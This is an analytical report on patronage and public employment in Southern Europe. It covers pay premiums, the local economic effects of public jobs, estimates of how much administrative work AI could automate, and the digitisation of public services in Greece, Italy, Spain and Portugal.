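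The composition of the workforce also still differs between North and South. Rizzica (2021), in *Public sector employment*, found higher staffing in the North for some services, such as health, and in the South for others, such as education. Southern public employees were also older and less educated, and southern administrations had more trouble replacing them and selecting the best candidates. A southern town hall may therefore have too many employees by one of the benchmarks but nobody who can manage procurement or a database.

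The pay gap appears to have persisted more than the surplus of posts. In 2024, public employees earned an average of 35,475 euros in Sicily and Sardinia and 34,015 euros in the North-West. Private employees averaged 17,898 euros in the islands and 28,852 euros in the North-West, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian business newspaper. Public pay was almost double private pay in the islands and 18% higher in the North-West.

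These raw averages exaggerate the premium. Many private workers in the islands have part-time or seasonal jobs, and public employees differ from them in age and education. The higher public average in the South probably also reflects the older age of public employees there. The gap may have narrowed a little nationally, since private pay rose by 14.7% between 2014 and 2024 and public pay by 11.7%. But public pay still doesn't follow local conditions, and this mismatch caused the southern premium in the 1990s.

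### Greece, Spain and Portugal

Elsewhere in Southern Europe, the debt crisis made public jobs less valuable. Caballero, Ghirelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Public-Private Wage Gap in the Euro Area*, compared the pay of similar public and private workers between 2007 and 2021. Public wage premiums fell during the crisis, most in countries that received EU financial assistance, and had only partly recovered a decade later. The reductions lasted longer where governments had made larger cuts.

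Greece, Portugal and Spain were in the assisted group, where measures on public pay and staffing made up about a third of total spending cuts. Premiums in these countries were therefore probably lower in 2021 than before the crisis. Families there may still need public jobs as much as they did, since a Greek clerk whose pay fell along with everyone else's may have had no better alternative than before.

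Within a country, the premium varies by person and place. Earlier research reviewed by Caballero and colleagues found higher premiums for women, younger workers and lower-paid workers. *Local Labor Market Effects of Public Employment* (Jofre-Monseny, Silva and Vázquez-Grenno, 2016) describes a substantial premium in Spain that is especially large in small provincial capitals, because public pay varies less across the country than private pay. The premium therefore works most like income support in junior posts in provincial towns, and much less so for a senior engineer in Madrid, who could probably earn as much or more in a private company.

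The Spanish study also contains direct evidence that governments used public jobs to cushion local job losses. Between 1980 and 2001, public employment in Spain grew from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, and more of the new jobs went to cities in economic trouble. For every 100 private jobs that a city stood to lose because its industries were declining nationally, it gained about 19 public ones.

### What happens to a town when public jobs disappear

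A public salary supports more people than the household that receives it, because the family spends part of the money in local shops and cafés, which lose customers if the job disappears. But public employees also compete for housing, and the state competes with private employers for staff, which raises local costs. A factory that sells its products elsewhere gains little from local shoppers but still bears the higher costs, so it may benefit when the public sector shrinks.

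In Italy the second effect was strong. Auricchio, Ciani and colleagues (2020), in *Life after public employment retrenchment*, studied municipalities between the 2001 and 2011 censuses, when the central government restricted the replacement of public employees who left. They predicted each municipality's job losses from the number and type of public jobs it had in 2001 and the national trend in each type. Comparing actual cuts would have been misleading, because a municipality's economy might have influenced how many public jobs it kept. The restrictions took little account of local conditions, so the predicted losses should have little to do with how a municipality was otherwise doing.

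Towns that lost more public jobs gained more private ones. In their VoxEU summary, the economists estimate that each additional public job displaces nearly 0.7 private jobs, so a town that loses ten public jobs gains almost seven private ones and has about three fewer jobs overall. Nearly all the effect was in manufacturing. House prices moved with public employment, which fits the idea that public jobs had made these places more expensive for other employers.

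The estimate compares towns, so it doesn't establish that private employment rose in Italy as a whole. A company may have expanded in one town instead of another. The working-age population also grew by more than total employment in towns where public employment increased, which suggests that the prospect of a state job attracts people or keeps them from leaving. When the state stops hiring, some of the young people who would have applied presumably go elsewhere.

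Jofre-Monseny and colleagues found the opposite in Spain. They studied 83 urban areas during the large expansion of public employment after the dictatorship ended. Because governments had placed jobs in struggling cities, a plain comparison would make public employment look less helpful than it was. To avoid this bias, they used a map from 1833. Cities that became provincial capitals that year attracted more public jobs 150 years later, about 1.6 more per 100 inhabitants each decade, for reasons unrelated to their recent economic conditions.

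Each additional public job in these cities led to about 1.3 additional private jobs, mostly in services and construction, with no clear effect on manufacturing. Yet unemployment hardly changed, because each public job also added about 2.7 people to the city's labour force, many of them migrants from the surrounding countryside. By the study's estimate, increasing public employment by half would lower a city's unemployment rate only from 15.6% to 15.0%.

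Both groups of economists point to housing as a reason for the difference. The Spanish results come mainly from small provincial capitals with plenty of land to build on, so new public employees could find homes without driving up everyone's costs. Italian towns have a more rigid housing supply. Research on England, where planning rules are strict, fits this explanation because it found that public jobs changed the mix of private jobs without increasing their total. In the Spanish study's model, public jobs displace private ones if people can't move between cities.

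The effect probably also depends on whether public jobs are being added or cut. A growing city can build new houses, but a shrinking one keeps the houses it has, so prices fall and the town becomes cheaper for the employers who remain. The Spanish result therefore doesn't imply that a city would lose 1.3 private jobs for each public job cut. The public jobs also differed. Spain was building up its public services almost from scratch, and a new hospital or university may attract people and businesses in a way that an extra registry clerk doesn't. And an Italian municipality is often much smaller than a Spanish urban area, so more of its residents' spending goes to shops in the next town, and the local figures don't include the benefit of that spending.

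Research from other countries suggests, though not uniformly, that public jobs displace private ones. *The effects of public sector employment on the economy*, an IZA World of Labor review for policymakers, concludes that most evidence finds public jobs drawing workers away from private ones. Public wages that do not vary with local productivity, such as Italy's, can also raise unemployment, according to the review. But in *Public wages, public employment, and business cycle volatility*, Boeing-Reicher and Caponi found at most slight displacement in US metropolitan areas, and private employment there fluctuated less where the public sector was larger. A town that gives up its public jobs may gain private ones in ordinary years but suffer more in a recession.

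The Italian study is more relevant if governments automate office work by leaving posts empty, since it examined the effects of such attrition. Its average may still be too optimistic for a town in Calabria, because the new jobs were in manufacturing and a place with hardly any factories has few employers to benefit from cheaper housing and available workers.

Even a town that gains private jobs may lose income. Suppose a Sicilian municipality leaves ten permanent posts empty, each paying the national average for local government of 32,571 euros. It forgoes about 326,000 euros a year in wages paid from public budgets. If the town gains seven private jobs at the islands' private-sector average of 17,898 euros, they bring in about 125,000 euros, leaving a loss of about 200,000. Factory jobs may pay more than that average, which would narrow the gap. Most of the loss falls on the younger people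 who would have earned those public salaries for the next thirty or forty years, and on the shops where they would have spent them.

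## Which administrative work can AI do, and are those the patronage jobs?

Suppose a widow in the Calabrian town applies for a housing allowance. Someone or something has to take in her application, check who she is, read her documents, apply the eligibility rule, settle whatever the rule leaves open and pay her. If she objects, someone must hear her appeal.

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of system that could help, three of which matter here. Ordinary software follows rules that people wrote into its code. A language model has learned from large amounts of text and can read, summarise and write it. AI agents are usually language models with access to other programs.

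| Step | What can do most of it in late 2026 | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | An online form, with a language model answering questions | Helps applicants who can't manage the form |
| Identity check | Ordinary software linked to a population register | Sees people whose records are missing or don't match |
| Document check | A language model reads the lease and payslips, and an agent compares them with other registers | Examines unclear papers and suspected forgeries |
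| Eligibility rule | Ordinary software | Writes, tests and corrects the rule |
| Judgement | A language model summarises the file and drafts a decision | Decides, and answers for the decision |
| Payment | Ordinary software | Investigates errors and unusual cases |
| Appeal | A language model organises the file | Hears the case and rules on it |

Identity checks, eligibility rules and payments can be automated without AI if the registers are linked, so a lack of AI would not explain why a town still employs clerks for these steps. Governments have automated such work for years. *When does automation in government thrive or flounder?* (Estevez, Janowski and Roseth, 2024) includes child benefits in Norway, social welfare in Sweden and school transport benefits in Spain among its twelve case studies.

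Automation can also fail at simple steps. Florida, Texas and California built ordinary software to decide who qualifies for benefits, and Rystrøm and colleagues note that its failures typically came from incorrectly coded rules. Even a correctly coded rule can have unintended effects. For example, a rule that refuses a benefit after six months without work may exclude women on maternity leave.

Automating intake may save staff time mainly by shifting the work to applicants. The Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, describes how Indiana stopped having experienced caseworkers interview applicants and used online forms, a telephone line and faxed documents instead. New call-centre staff could not cope with the complicated cases, and refusals rose by 50%. A chatbot might have helped those applicants, but chatbots can also give wrong advice. New York City's told employers they could take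 a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal. Language models have improved a great deal since then, but a city still needs to test one on its own regulations to find out where it goes wrong.

Decisions that require judgement, such as whether a widow's adult son who works abroad for most of the year belongs to her household, are harder to automate, though a language model will readily produce an answer. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), which deals with child welfare, argues that high-stakes casework is inherently uncertain and that language models should support officials' discretion. Administrative law in most democracies also requires officials to give reasons for decisions with serious consequences, and a language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation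 gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made by machine alone, although national law can allow exceptions with safeguards.

These rules require a person to take responsibility for a refusal, but that person need not spend an hour on every file. If AI prepares the cases, one official might sign decisions that previously kept several people busy. But the workload may grow, because applicants can use AI agents too, and they will probably file more claims when filing is easy.

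### Counting the work AI could do

In *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (2024), Straub, Hashem and colleagues, mainly at the Alan Turing Institute, tried to estimate how much of this work Britain's entire central government does. They found 377 online services handling about 965 million transactions a year, of which more than 600 million were checks on whether a vehicle was taxed. They concentrated on 201 services that required a decision, which handled about 143 million transactions.

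They used each service's web page to work out what officials would have to do to complete a request. They then matched this work to tasks on an international list and classed each task as routine or non-routine. A service's score is the share of its tasks that are routine, so a service with six routine tasks out of eight scores 0.75. Following earlier research on automation, they called services that scored 0.75 or higher highly automatable. These services handled 84% of the 143 million transactions.

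The 84% is a share of transactions and is a poor guide to working time. Straub and colleagues calculated that saving one minute on each highly automatable transaction would free about 1,200 person-years of work annually. The UK had around 500,000 civil servants, so this is roughly 0.24% of their time. Saving ten minutes on each transaction would free about 2.4%.

The method has other weaknesses, most of which the study acknowledges. The researchers had no measure of how much of the work software was already doing. They gave every task equal weight, so filing a document counted as much as assessing a claim. They worked from web pages, without help from the offices concerned. They counted new applications but not the work of keeping existing claims going. For example, Britain had about 444,000 new claims a year for its main disability benefit and almost 1.4 million existing ones. They also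 left out local government, where many patronage jobs are.

Benefits were among the least automatable areas on this measure, and appeals against immigration decisions scored especially low. But the measure is based on the assumption that machines can do only routine tasks, which language models had already made doubtful. When Straub and colleagues re-examined 20 services with fewer routine tasks, they judged that generative AI had medium potential in 14 of them and high potential in one. The measure is therefore a better guide to what ordinary software can do than to what AI can do in late 2026.

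### What newer estimates add

A more detailed estimate starts from jobs instead of services. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025, updated August 2026) extracted 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 British civil service job adverts. Eight language models scored each task from 0 to 1 for how much of it current AI systems could perform. Fifteen human experts scored a small sample and ranked the tasks in much the same order as the models.

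The average job scored 0.36, meaning AI could do about 36% of it. Seniority made little difference, as the share ranged only from 30% to 37% across grades. Nearly two-thirds of the variation was between tasks within the same job, so a typical official has some tasks that AI can do and others that it can't. Automating a third of three clerks' work saves one clerk's time, but no post becomes unnecessary until a manager divides the remaining work between two people.

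Ledingham and colleagues put 30,730 of about 492,000 full-time posts in a group they call "Displacement", where AI exposure is high and similar across all of a job's tasks. They took the quarter of posts with the highest exposure, and then the quarter of those with the least variation between tasks. This rule selects one-sixteenth of posts (6.25%) however much AI can do, so the group's size is not an estimate of how many posts could disappear. Even in this group, AI could do only 48% of the average job.

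The scores are also least certain for junior clerks. The tasks that caused the most disagreement were mostly clerical. About half of the language models gave these tasks scores near zero and half gave high ones, because they differed over whether somebody had to be physically present. The average is probably too low, though, because job adverts tend to leave out dull administrative tasks and the scores refer to AI systems from late 2025 and early 2026. Older versions of two of the language models gave scores about 0.1 lower, so estimates seem to rise as AI improves.

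Two studies estimate that similar numbers of Italian public employees are at risk from AI. Il Sole 24 Ore's *With artificial intelligence 218,000 employees at risk* (2024) reports research by FPA in which AI would help 1.8 million public employees, or 57% of the total, and could fully replace the duties of another 218,000. The newspaper calls this 12 in every 100 employees, but by its own figures it is about 7. Randstad Research's *charting a new pa-th forward* (2026), from the research arm of a staffing company, puts 245,000 office workers at high risk. This is a larger share, about a fifth of the people it counts, because it leaves out schools and the health service.

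Randstad Research attributes the office workers' risk to "traditional automation" of repetitive tasks. It sees AI mainly as helping managers and specialists, and describes low-skilled staff as almost immune to it. Other research finds that newer technology affects better-educated people more. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) compares several measures of exposure. A well-known measure from 2017 ranked office support and maintenance work highest, while newer ones rank business, computing and education highest, with office support still fairly exposed. *Artificial intelligence and the labor market in Spain* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026) likewise finds exposure to generative AI concentrated among educated, higher-paid workers.

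Clerks are therefore exposed to AI on nearly every measure, while cleaners and caretakers are not. But few jobs consist entirely of tasks that AI can do, according to an International Labour Organization (ILO) index reported by UN News (2025). In rich countries, the occupations most at risk account for 9.6% of women's employment, nearly three times the share for men, so if governments cut office jobs, the workers who lose wages will often be women.

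### How good are the tests of office agents?

Unlike exposure scores, which are judgements about what AI could do, tests can measure what an agent actually does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents a system that can fill in online forms, update customer records and draft summaries, tasks a town clerk might recognise. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI operates a computer, it scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's level, an agent could save a clerk a lot of time preparing files, but a benefits office would still want somebody to check them.

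A general computer test is only a limited guide to how well an agent would work in a benefits office, where a mistake at one step affects all the later ones. Suppose an agent gets each of the seven steps in the widow's claim right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them, it will handle about 87 claims in 100 correctly (0.98⁷ ≈ 0.87). The other 13 applicants may receive the wrong amount or nothing. An office would also need to know whether the mistakes mostly affect particular groups, such as applicants with foreign names or people who write poor Italian.

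Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, looked for tests that could answer such questions. The tests had to follow a whole process, use realistic tasks, cover work specific to the public sector, and report both cost and fairness. The researchers screened more than 1,300 papers with a language model, comparing its labels with their own on a sample, and found none that met all the criteria.

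Only 1.9% of the papers reported fairness and 20.7% reported cost, and just one reported both. Eight tests followed a process specific to the public sector. Rystrøm and colleagues give examples from court administration, climate finance, logistics and security, which are not much like administering a housing allowance. The language model often disagreed with the researchers about whether a test followed a whole process, but it tended to classify more tests as doing so than they did. Such mistakes would make good tests look more common than they are.

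The review shows that officials lack good evidence, not that agents would fail. A town that wants to use an agent could run it on a few hundred old claims and compare the results with its staff's decisions. This would be much cheaper than a general test, but the comparison would be only as reliable as the old decisions, and some of those would have been wrong in an office where favours were common.

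### Are the exposed posts the patronage posts?

Neither studies of exposure nor the patronage studies described earlier record both a job's exposure to AI and how people got it. The table therefore compares exposure and patronage for the kinds of post already discussed. The second column is inferred from the exposure research and the third from the hiring rules.

| Post | How much could AI do? | What a politician can influence |
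|---|---|---|
| Permanent clerk who passed a national examination | A good deal | When the post opens, and perhaps later transfers |
| Clerk on a municipal fixed-term contract | A good deal | Hiring and renewal |
| Cleaner or caretaker on a fixed-term contract | Very little | Hiring and renewal |
| Nursery assistant on a fixed-term contract | Little beyond paperwork | Hiring and renewal |
| Mayor's adviser or appointed manager | Some drafting and analysis | The choice of person |

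AI can clearly do the work in some patronage jobs. A clerk on a temporary municipal contract, for example, does work that AI can do and depends on a politician for renewal. But many other patronage jobs are harder to automate. The OPAP cleaners in Greece had the kind of insecure job that suits a patron, but a language model can't do physical work. Higher up, Brazilian mayors could choose people for managerial posts and positions of trust. AI can write an adviser's memos, but it can't replace the adviser if the mayor wants a loyal person nearby.

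Many of the posts most exposed to AI are permanent office jobs that people win by examination. These jobs are valuable to households, but politicians have less say over who gets them. If governments automate this work as staff leave, patronage jobs could make up a larger share of those that remain. Suppose a town has ten clerks who passed an examination and ten manual workers on contracts that the mayor renews. If five clerks retire and software takes over their work, the share of posts the mayor controls rises from half to two-thirds.

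A job title may also misrepresent the work. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, in a working paper for the ILO, found that workers in developing countries do far fewer of the analytical tasks that generative AI targets, even in occupations that researchers class as highly exposed. This result may matter more for Brazil, India and Albania than for Greece and Italy, which are rich countries. But the same problem could arise within a country. A British advert for an administrative officer lists tasks that someone presumably wants done, but a post a mayor invented for a supporter may have the same title and hardly any tasks.

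### When the wage is the purpose of the post

Exposure estimates assume that people spend their paid hours on the tasks in their job description. Ledingham and colleagues, for instance, multiply each salary by the share of the job's content that AI could do. For the British civil service this comes to £7.5 billion out of a wage bill of £21.1 billion, though they stress that the figure is not a forecast of savings. In an office with little to do, the calculation also needs the share of paid time that produces something useful:

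value of the time AI frees = salary × useful share of time × share of that work AI can do

Suppose two clerks each earn 30,000 euros a year and AI can do 36% of the useful work in both offices. The first clerk is busy for 90% of the day, so AI frees time worth about 9,700 euros a year. The second is busy for 20% of the day, so AI frees time worth about 2,200 euros. The government was already paying the second clerk 24,000 euros a year for time without useful work. It could have stopped paying for that time without AI, by giving the clerk's few real tasks to a colleague and leaving the post empty when the clerk retired.

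If the government kept that post because a family needed the income or a councillor wanted the family's support, automating the tasks doesn't remove either reason for keeping it. The clerk may even welcome software that does the tedious part of the job. An office like this could adopt AI quickly and with little opposition, but it would save almost nothing because it would still pay the clerk's salary.

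The number of posts like this is uncertain. The estimates of surplus staff in southern Italy don't measure idleness, and many of the additional employees were teachers. The argument is strongest for invented posts and overstaffed offices, and it doesn't apply to a hard-working clerk who has a patron. Residents might also benefit even where the government saves no money. Southern town halls had more staff and worse ratings than northern ones, so an agent that issued certificates the same day would be an improvement even if all the existing staff stayed on the payroll.

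A reasonable reply is that AI would make idle posts harder to defend. Overstaffing works as a hidden transfer only while taxpayers can't tell how many clerks a registry needs. Once an AI agent issued the certificates and the system recorded who handled each request, taxpayers could tell more easily, and some would probably press for cuts.

The pressure would probably matter most when people retire, because it is easier not to replace a clerk who had no tasks than to dismiss one. FPA's researchers also expected computers to take over mostly as people retired, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. British government departments have advertised relatively fewer jobs in the occupations more exposed to AI since late 2023, which fits this expectation, though Ledingham and colleagues can't establish that AI was the cause.

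But idleness matters politically only if somebody who objects to it finds out and has the power to act. In a small town, people often know which posts are comfortable, and some of them hope to get one. The mayor may control the records. A manager can also easily give an idle clerk something to do. For example, in an experiment in the British study, Ledingham and colleagues asked a language model to redesign 10,000 civil service jobs by removing tasks that AI could perform and adding more productive ones. Two-thirds of the replacement tasks consisted of reviewing or checking AI output. Where time was left over, the model filled it mostly with trackers, regular summaries and quality samples.

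Nobody in that experiment was trying to protect a job. A mayor who wanted to protect a clerk's job could add "verifies automated decisions" to the job description, and the law might even require such a check for benefit refusals. An outsider would then struggle to tell a useful check from an invented one without knowing how often the clerk had corrected the machine.

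## What have Greece, Italy, Spain and Portugal digitised, and how?

Before governments in Southern Europe linked their records, people often had to take information the state already held from one public office to another. For example, a Greek mother who wanted a nursery place might have needed a certificate of family status from the registry and an income statement from the tax office. A municipal clerk would then copy the details from both into a file.

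Most of the digital reforms in Greece, Italy, Spain and Portugal spare people from carrying documents between offices, and they work in much the same way. For example, a mother applying to her municipality logs in with a digital identity, so the municipality knows who she is. Its software sends her tax number to the tax register and requests only the information it needs, such as the family's income last year. The register returns the figure, and both systems log the exchange. The EU calls this the "once-only" principle, because people give the state each piece of information only once.

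The clerk who used to print the income statement keeps the job but sees fewer people. No minister has to abolish a post or confront a union over it, so a government can build such a system without first deciding what to do with the staff. It makes that decision later, when the clerk retires and somebody asks for a replacement.

Direct links between individual offices quickly become unmanageable. Greece had 2,697 public bodies in October 2025, according to *Πολιτικές ενδυνάμωσης ανθρώπινου δυναμικού στη Δημόσια Διοίκηση* (2026), a presentation on public staffing by the deputy interior minister, Vivi Charalampogianni. Connecting every pair would take about 3.6 million links (2,697 × 2,696 ÷ 2). Most pairs have nothing to exchange, but connecting even 1% of them would take about 36,000. With a central hub, each body needs only one connection. The hub also gives whoever runs it considerable influence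 over the other offices, which is one reason these projects usually have a sponsor near the top of government.

Linked registers depend on accurate entries. If the registry and the tax office spell the mother's surname differently, the query may find nothing, and she has to go to the counter. Registers that began on paper contain many such mismatches, so linking them can create work for clerks in the first few years.

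### Greece's tax system and citizen service centres

Greece started with taxes. In the late 1990s the finance ministry used EU money to connect local tax offices through an information system called TAXIS. Soon afterwards people could file returns on its website, TAXISnet, instead of at the counter of their local tax office. Filing online was optional at first, but during the debt crisis the government made it compulsory for income tax. Greece's creditors also wanted ministers to have less control over tax collection, and in 2017 a new body, the Independent Authority for Public Revenue (AADE), took over collection from the finance ministry.

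Compulsory tax filing gave most Greek households a TAXISnet username, even though many older people let an accountant file for them. The state later used the same login for its other online services. Greece therefore had a widely used digital identity before it had many services to use it for, whereas Italy had to persuade people to sign up for a new one.

Greece's citizen service centres, known as KEP, date from 2002. A KEP is a single local counter where a clerk requests certificates from other offices on a person's behalf. The network grew to more than a thousand centres, most of them in town halls, and saved villagers many trips to the nearest city. Citizens still needed the certificates, but a public employee now fetched them. Politicians could like this kind of modernisation because it improved the service and also created public jobs in nearly every municipality.

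### The gov.gr portal

When Kyriakos Mitsotakis became prime minister in July 2019, he created a Ministry of Digital Governance and moved the unit that ran the tax system's computers into it. This gave the ministry control of both the login and the country's most complete register. In March 2020, as the pandemic closed public offices, the ministry opened gov.gr, a portal with around 500 services, most of which already existed on separate websites.

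One of the first new services was the solemn declaration, a signed statement that Greek offices require for many purposes. People used to take it to a KEP or a police station, where an employee confirmed the signature. On gov.gr the login establishes who is signing, and the document carries a code that the recipient can check. People could therefore bypass the KEP counters, which had earlier let them bypass other offices. The KEPs stayed open and still help people who can't or don't want to use the portal.

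Greece keeps a national register of administrative procedures, called Mitos, because officials can't remove a certificate from a procedure until they know that the procedure requires it. According to Charalampogianni, the register held 4,160 published procedures in January 2026, and another 176 were waiting for approval. Officials have described the published procedures but not necessarily put them online, so the total doesn't show how much of the state's work they have digitised.

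The Greek government usually reports use of its digital services in transactions, which by its count rose from fewer than 10 million in 2018 to more than a billion in 2022. That is about 100 a year for each of Greece's 10 million or so residents, and the total presumably includes many small events that nobody would think of as a visit to an office. It also doesn't show how many people never log in. In November 2025, Protothema's *OECD* (2025) reported that Greece was above the EU average on many digital indicators, including AI skills, but many pensioners could still depend on the KEP.

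### Where Greece has added AI

Greece has mostly added AI to systems that already existed. The assistant mAigov answers people's questions about public services, and a similar one, mAiGreece, serves visitors. Both came out of a collaboration with Microsoft, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. Assistants like these replace the information desk, but officials still decide cases. A wrong answer may lead someone to fill in the wrong form, which is less serious than wrongly refusing them a benefit.

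The Land Registry's system is closer to the official's own work. Before the registry records a property's new owner, somebody has to read the contract and supporting papers and check that the transfer is legally sound. To Vima describes the registry as the first Greek public institution to use Microsoft's version of OpenAI's technology for this legal review. The sponsors expect it to speed up registration. Its safety depends on how often it misses a defect in a title, and on whether a lawyer with a long queue still reads the papers properly after the system has summarised them.

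Greece's tax authority, AADE, which the government also put in charge of farm subsidies after a scandal, uses AI to combat tax evasion and advise taxpayers, according to Greek Reporter's *Greece Integrates AI Into Public Services, Aiming to Boost Efficiency and Transparency*. The advice only gives taxpayers information, but a system that looks for evasion may influence which businesses an inspector visits, a decision in which local inspectors used to have some say.

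The central government led the push. A High-Level Advisory Committee on AI, set up under the prime minister's office in November 2023, co-ordinated the plan for a national strategy, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. The digital ministry runs the strategy day to day, and a committee of ministers oversees it. The ministry is also moving public bodies' separate computer systems into one government cloud, which takes equipment and maintenance away from each body's own technical staff.

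EU money made this much easier. By the OECD's figures, the EU's post-pandemic recovery fund was to pay 88 million of the 109.1 million euros for a new central cloud and 62 million of the 76.6 million for a similar upgrade to the research network, about four-fifths of each. A Greek minister could therefore buy the systems without taking much from other budgets or promising staff savings to pay for them.

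The Greek newspaper To Vima repeats a Microsoft report's estimate that AI tools could save public servants up to 23 million working hours a week, but the estimate is evidently for a much larger country. Greece's staff register lists 824,285 people, including those in public bodies under private law, so each of them would have to save up to 28 hours a week.

### Italy's digital identity and population register

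Italy tried to abolish certificates by law before it had the technology to replace them. Since 2012, its public offices have been barred from asking people for certificates that another public office could provide. People sign a declaration instead, which the office is supposed to verify. But each of Italy's roughly 8,000 municipalities kept its own population register, so clerks often still had to write to each other to verify an address.

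The national population register, ANPR, closed that gap. A 2012 law had provided for it, but very few municipalities had joined by 2016, when prime minister Matteo Renzi put Diego Piacentini, an Amazon executive, in charge of a new digital team in the prime minister's office. The team helped municipalities and their software suppliers move the records one town at a time. The last municipality, San Teodoro in Sicily, joined in January 2022. By then people could download common certificates for free.

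With ANPR, residents of the Calabrian town no longer need the registry clerk for a routine certificate, and other public offices can consult the register themselves. The clerk still records births and deaths and checks whether people live where they claim to. The town keeps the clerk's post, although the national government runs the database.

People in Italy log in to public services with SPID, a digital identity introduced in 2016 and issued by private companies and the post office. It spread slowly until the pandemic, when people needed it to claim several bonuses. In 2021 the tax agency and the social security institute, among others, stopped accepting their own passwords from the public. By 2025 there were more than 40 million SPID identities in a country of 59 million people, though there were fewer users because one person can hold several. Many Italians also have an electronic identity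 card that does the same job.

In the 2024 survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, a little over half of Italians aged 16 to 74 had used a public authority's website or app in the past year, compared with an EU average of about 70%. Some people with a SPID digital identity probably don't use it themselves, either because they got it for one bonus and then forgot the password, or because a relative or an accountant handles everything for them.

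Use of online services is also lower in the South than in the North. Southern residents are less likely to be online, and southern town halls have had more trouble recruiting people who can manage a database. Online services are therefore weakest where public jobs matter most as income. A southern clerk may still have a full waiting room, which a mayor who wants to keep the post can use to justify it. The gap can also sustain itself, because a town that gets few online requests has little reason to improve its website.

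Italy received more from the recovery fund than any other country and assigned about six billion euros to digitising public administration. Much of the municipal money came as fixed sums for standard projects, such as moving records to the cloud or accepting SPID. A town chose a project, hired a supplier and received the money once the national digital department confirmed that the system worked. This suited small municipalities, which didn't have to write a long proposal. The scheme also paid them for installing a service regardless of how many people used it, and didn't require them to reduce counter staff.

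The fund makes its last payments at the end of 2026. Municipalities will then have to pay for licences and maintenance from their ordinary budgets, which also cover the salaries of the clerks whose work the systems have reduced. Many mayors may then have to compare the two costs for the first time.

### Portugal and Spain

Portugal's main programme, Simplex, began in 2006, five years before the country's bailout, so the creditors did not prompt it. A small unit close to the prime minister, José Sócrates, collected proposals from every ministry and published them as a yearly list with deadlines. It also reported which ones the ministries had carried out, so the public could see when a minister missed a deadline. Later governments of both main parties revived the name or the method.

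Many of Portugal's measures let people avoid dealing with a particular person or office. Empresa na Hora let them set up a company at one counter in about an hour, without a notary's deed. The Citizen Card replaced separate cards for identity, tax, social security, health and voting, each of which had its own office. Portugal also has citizen shops where, as in the Greek KEPs, several agencies share one building and staff help people who can't manage online.

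Portugal linked registers to give its electricity discount to far more poor households. When households had to apply, fewer than 200,000 received it. In 2016 the state began to compare tax and social security records with the energy companies' customer lists and to grant the discount automatically. Within about a year more than 600,000 households were receiving it. They didn't have to fill in a form, so clerks had no applications to receive, speed up or lose. Most of the new recipients had presumably been entitled to the discount all along.

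In 2007, Spain gave people a legal right to deal with the administration electronically. A 2015 law said they no longer had to submit documents that any public body already held, unless they objected to the office fetching them. Offices send their queries through a central data platform run by the national government. Spain introduced an electronic identity card in 2006, but few people used it because it required a card reader. A simpler login called Cl@ve followed in 2014.

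Regions and municipalities provide most Spanish public services, so the central government can offer them a platform but can't digitise those services for them. Some have made a lot of progress, and the automated school transport benefits mentioned earlier are a Spanish example. The recovery fund provided more than four billion euros for modernising public administration at all levels.

During the pandemic, many Spanish offices began to see people only by online appointment, and some kept the rule afterwards. Immigration offices digitised the queue but not the procedure, so applicants still had to bring their papers to a counter. Appointments there became so scarce that criminal groups used software to seize them and sold them to applicants.

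### How Greece presents AI to its employees

In December 2026 Greece's interior ministry was planning to train every public employee to use AI, according to Newpost.gr's *Σχέδιο για εκπαίδευση όλων των δημοσίων υπαλλήλων στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). All staff would first learn the same basics, whatever their education or rank, and those whose duties required it could go on to advanced courses. The ministry is also developing a "living lab" to try out AI in real administrative procedures.

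In July 2024 the ministry and Google began an AI course for 500 Greek public employees, according to Protothema's *Civil servants trained by Google on AI* (2024). By December 2026 the National Centre for Public Administration and Local Government, the state's training body, had recorded more than 59,000 participations in AI courses since 2023. That would be about 7% of the staff register if each participation were a different person, but the real share is probably lower because an employee who takes several courses may be counted more than once.

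AI also now makes up much of the centre's digital training. From 2023 to 2025, the centre recorded 85,772 participations in digital courses, 35,839 of them in AI, according to Protothema's *New Ministry of Interior–Google partnership to boost AI skills* (2026). The later totals imply roughly 30,000 more in 2026, up to about three-quarters of them in AI. The average webinar had 1,130 participants, so most probably watched a demonstration rather than practising on their own files with someone to correct them.

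Google and Microsoft help provide the courses, which teach their own products, including Gemini and Copilot. In the course surveys, 94.2% of participants planned to apply what they had learned, and 85.65% saw a practical use for AI in their daily work. Google's regional director presented the second result as 85% viewing AI as a practical ally. But the participants had chosen or agreed to take an AI course, and the organisers were asking the questions. Employees who dislike computers or fear that AI will make their jobs unnecessary were less likely to attend.

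The ministry addresses that fear indirectly, by describing AI as support for employees. Charalampogianni told the Athens-Macedonian News Agency that AI could automate repetitive procedures and give employees more time for complicated cases and for serving the public. In Newpost.gr's version of her remarks, the employee "keeps control", evaluates the results and is responsible for the final decision.

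A new guide to generative AI in public offices takes the same approach. The interior and digital ministries presented it on 7 December 2026, and its suggested uses include drafting documents and translating texts, according to Skai.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη στο Δημόσιο* (2026). It emphasises data security and human oversight, according to iefimerida.gr's *Οδηγός για τη χρήση της παραγωγικής Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης στο Δημόσιο* (2026).

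Human oversight is useful for reasons other than protecting jobs, since language models make mistakes and citizens need someone to appeal to. Saying that a person will make the final decision is also the easiest message for a government to give to hundreds of thousands of employees who vote. It reassures both careful caseworkers and clerks with very little to do. It does not commit the ministry to any policy on vacancies, so the ministry could train everyone now and a later government could still leave posts empty when people retire.

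### Asking the employees

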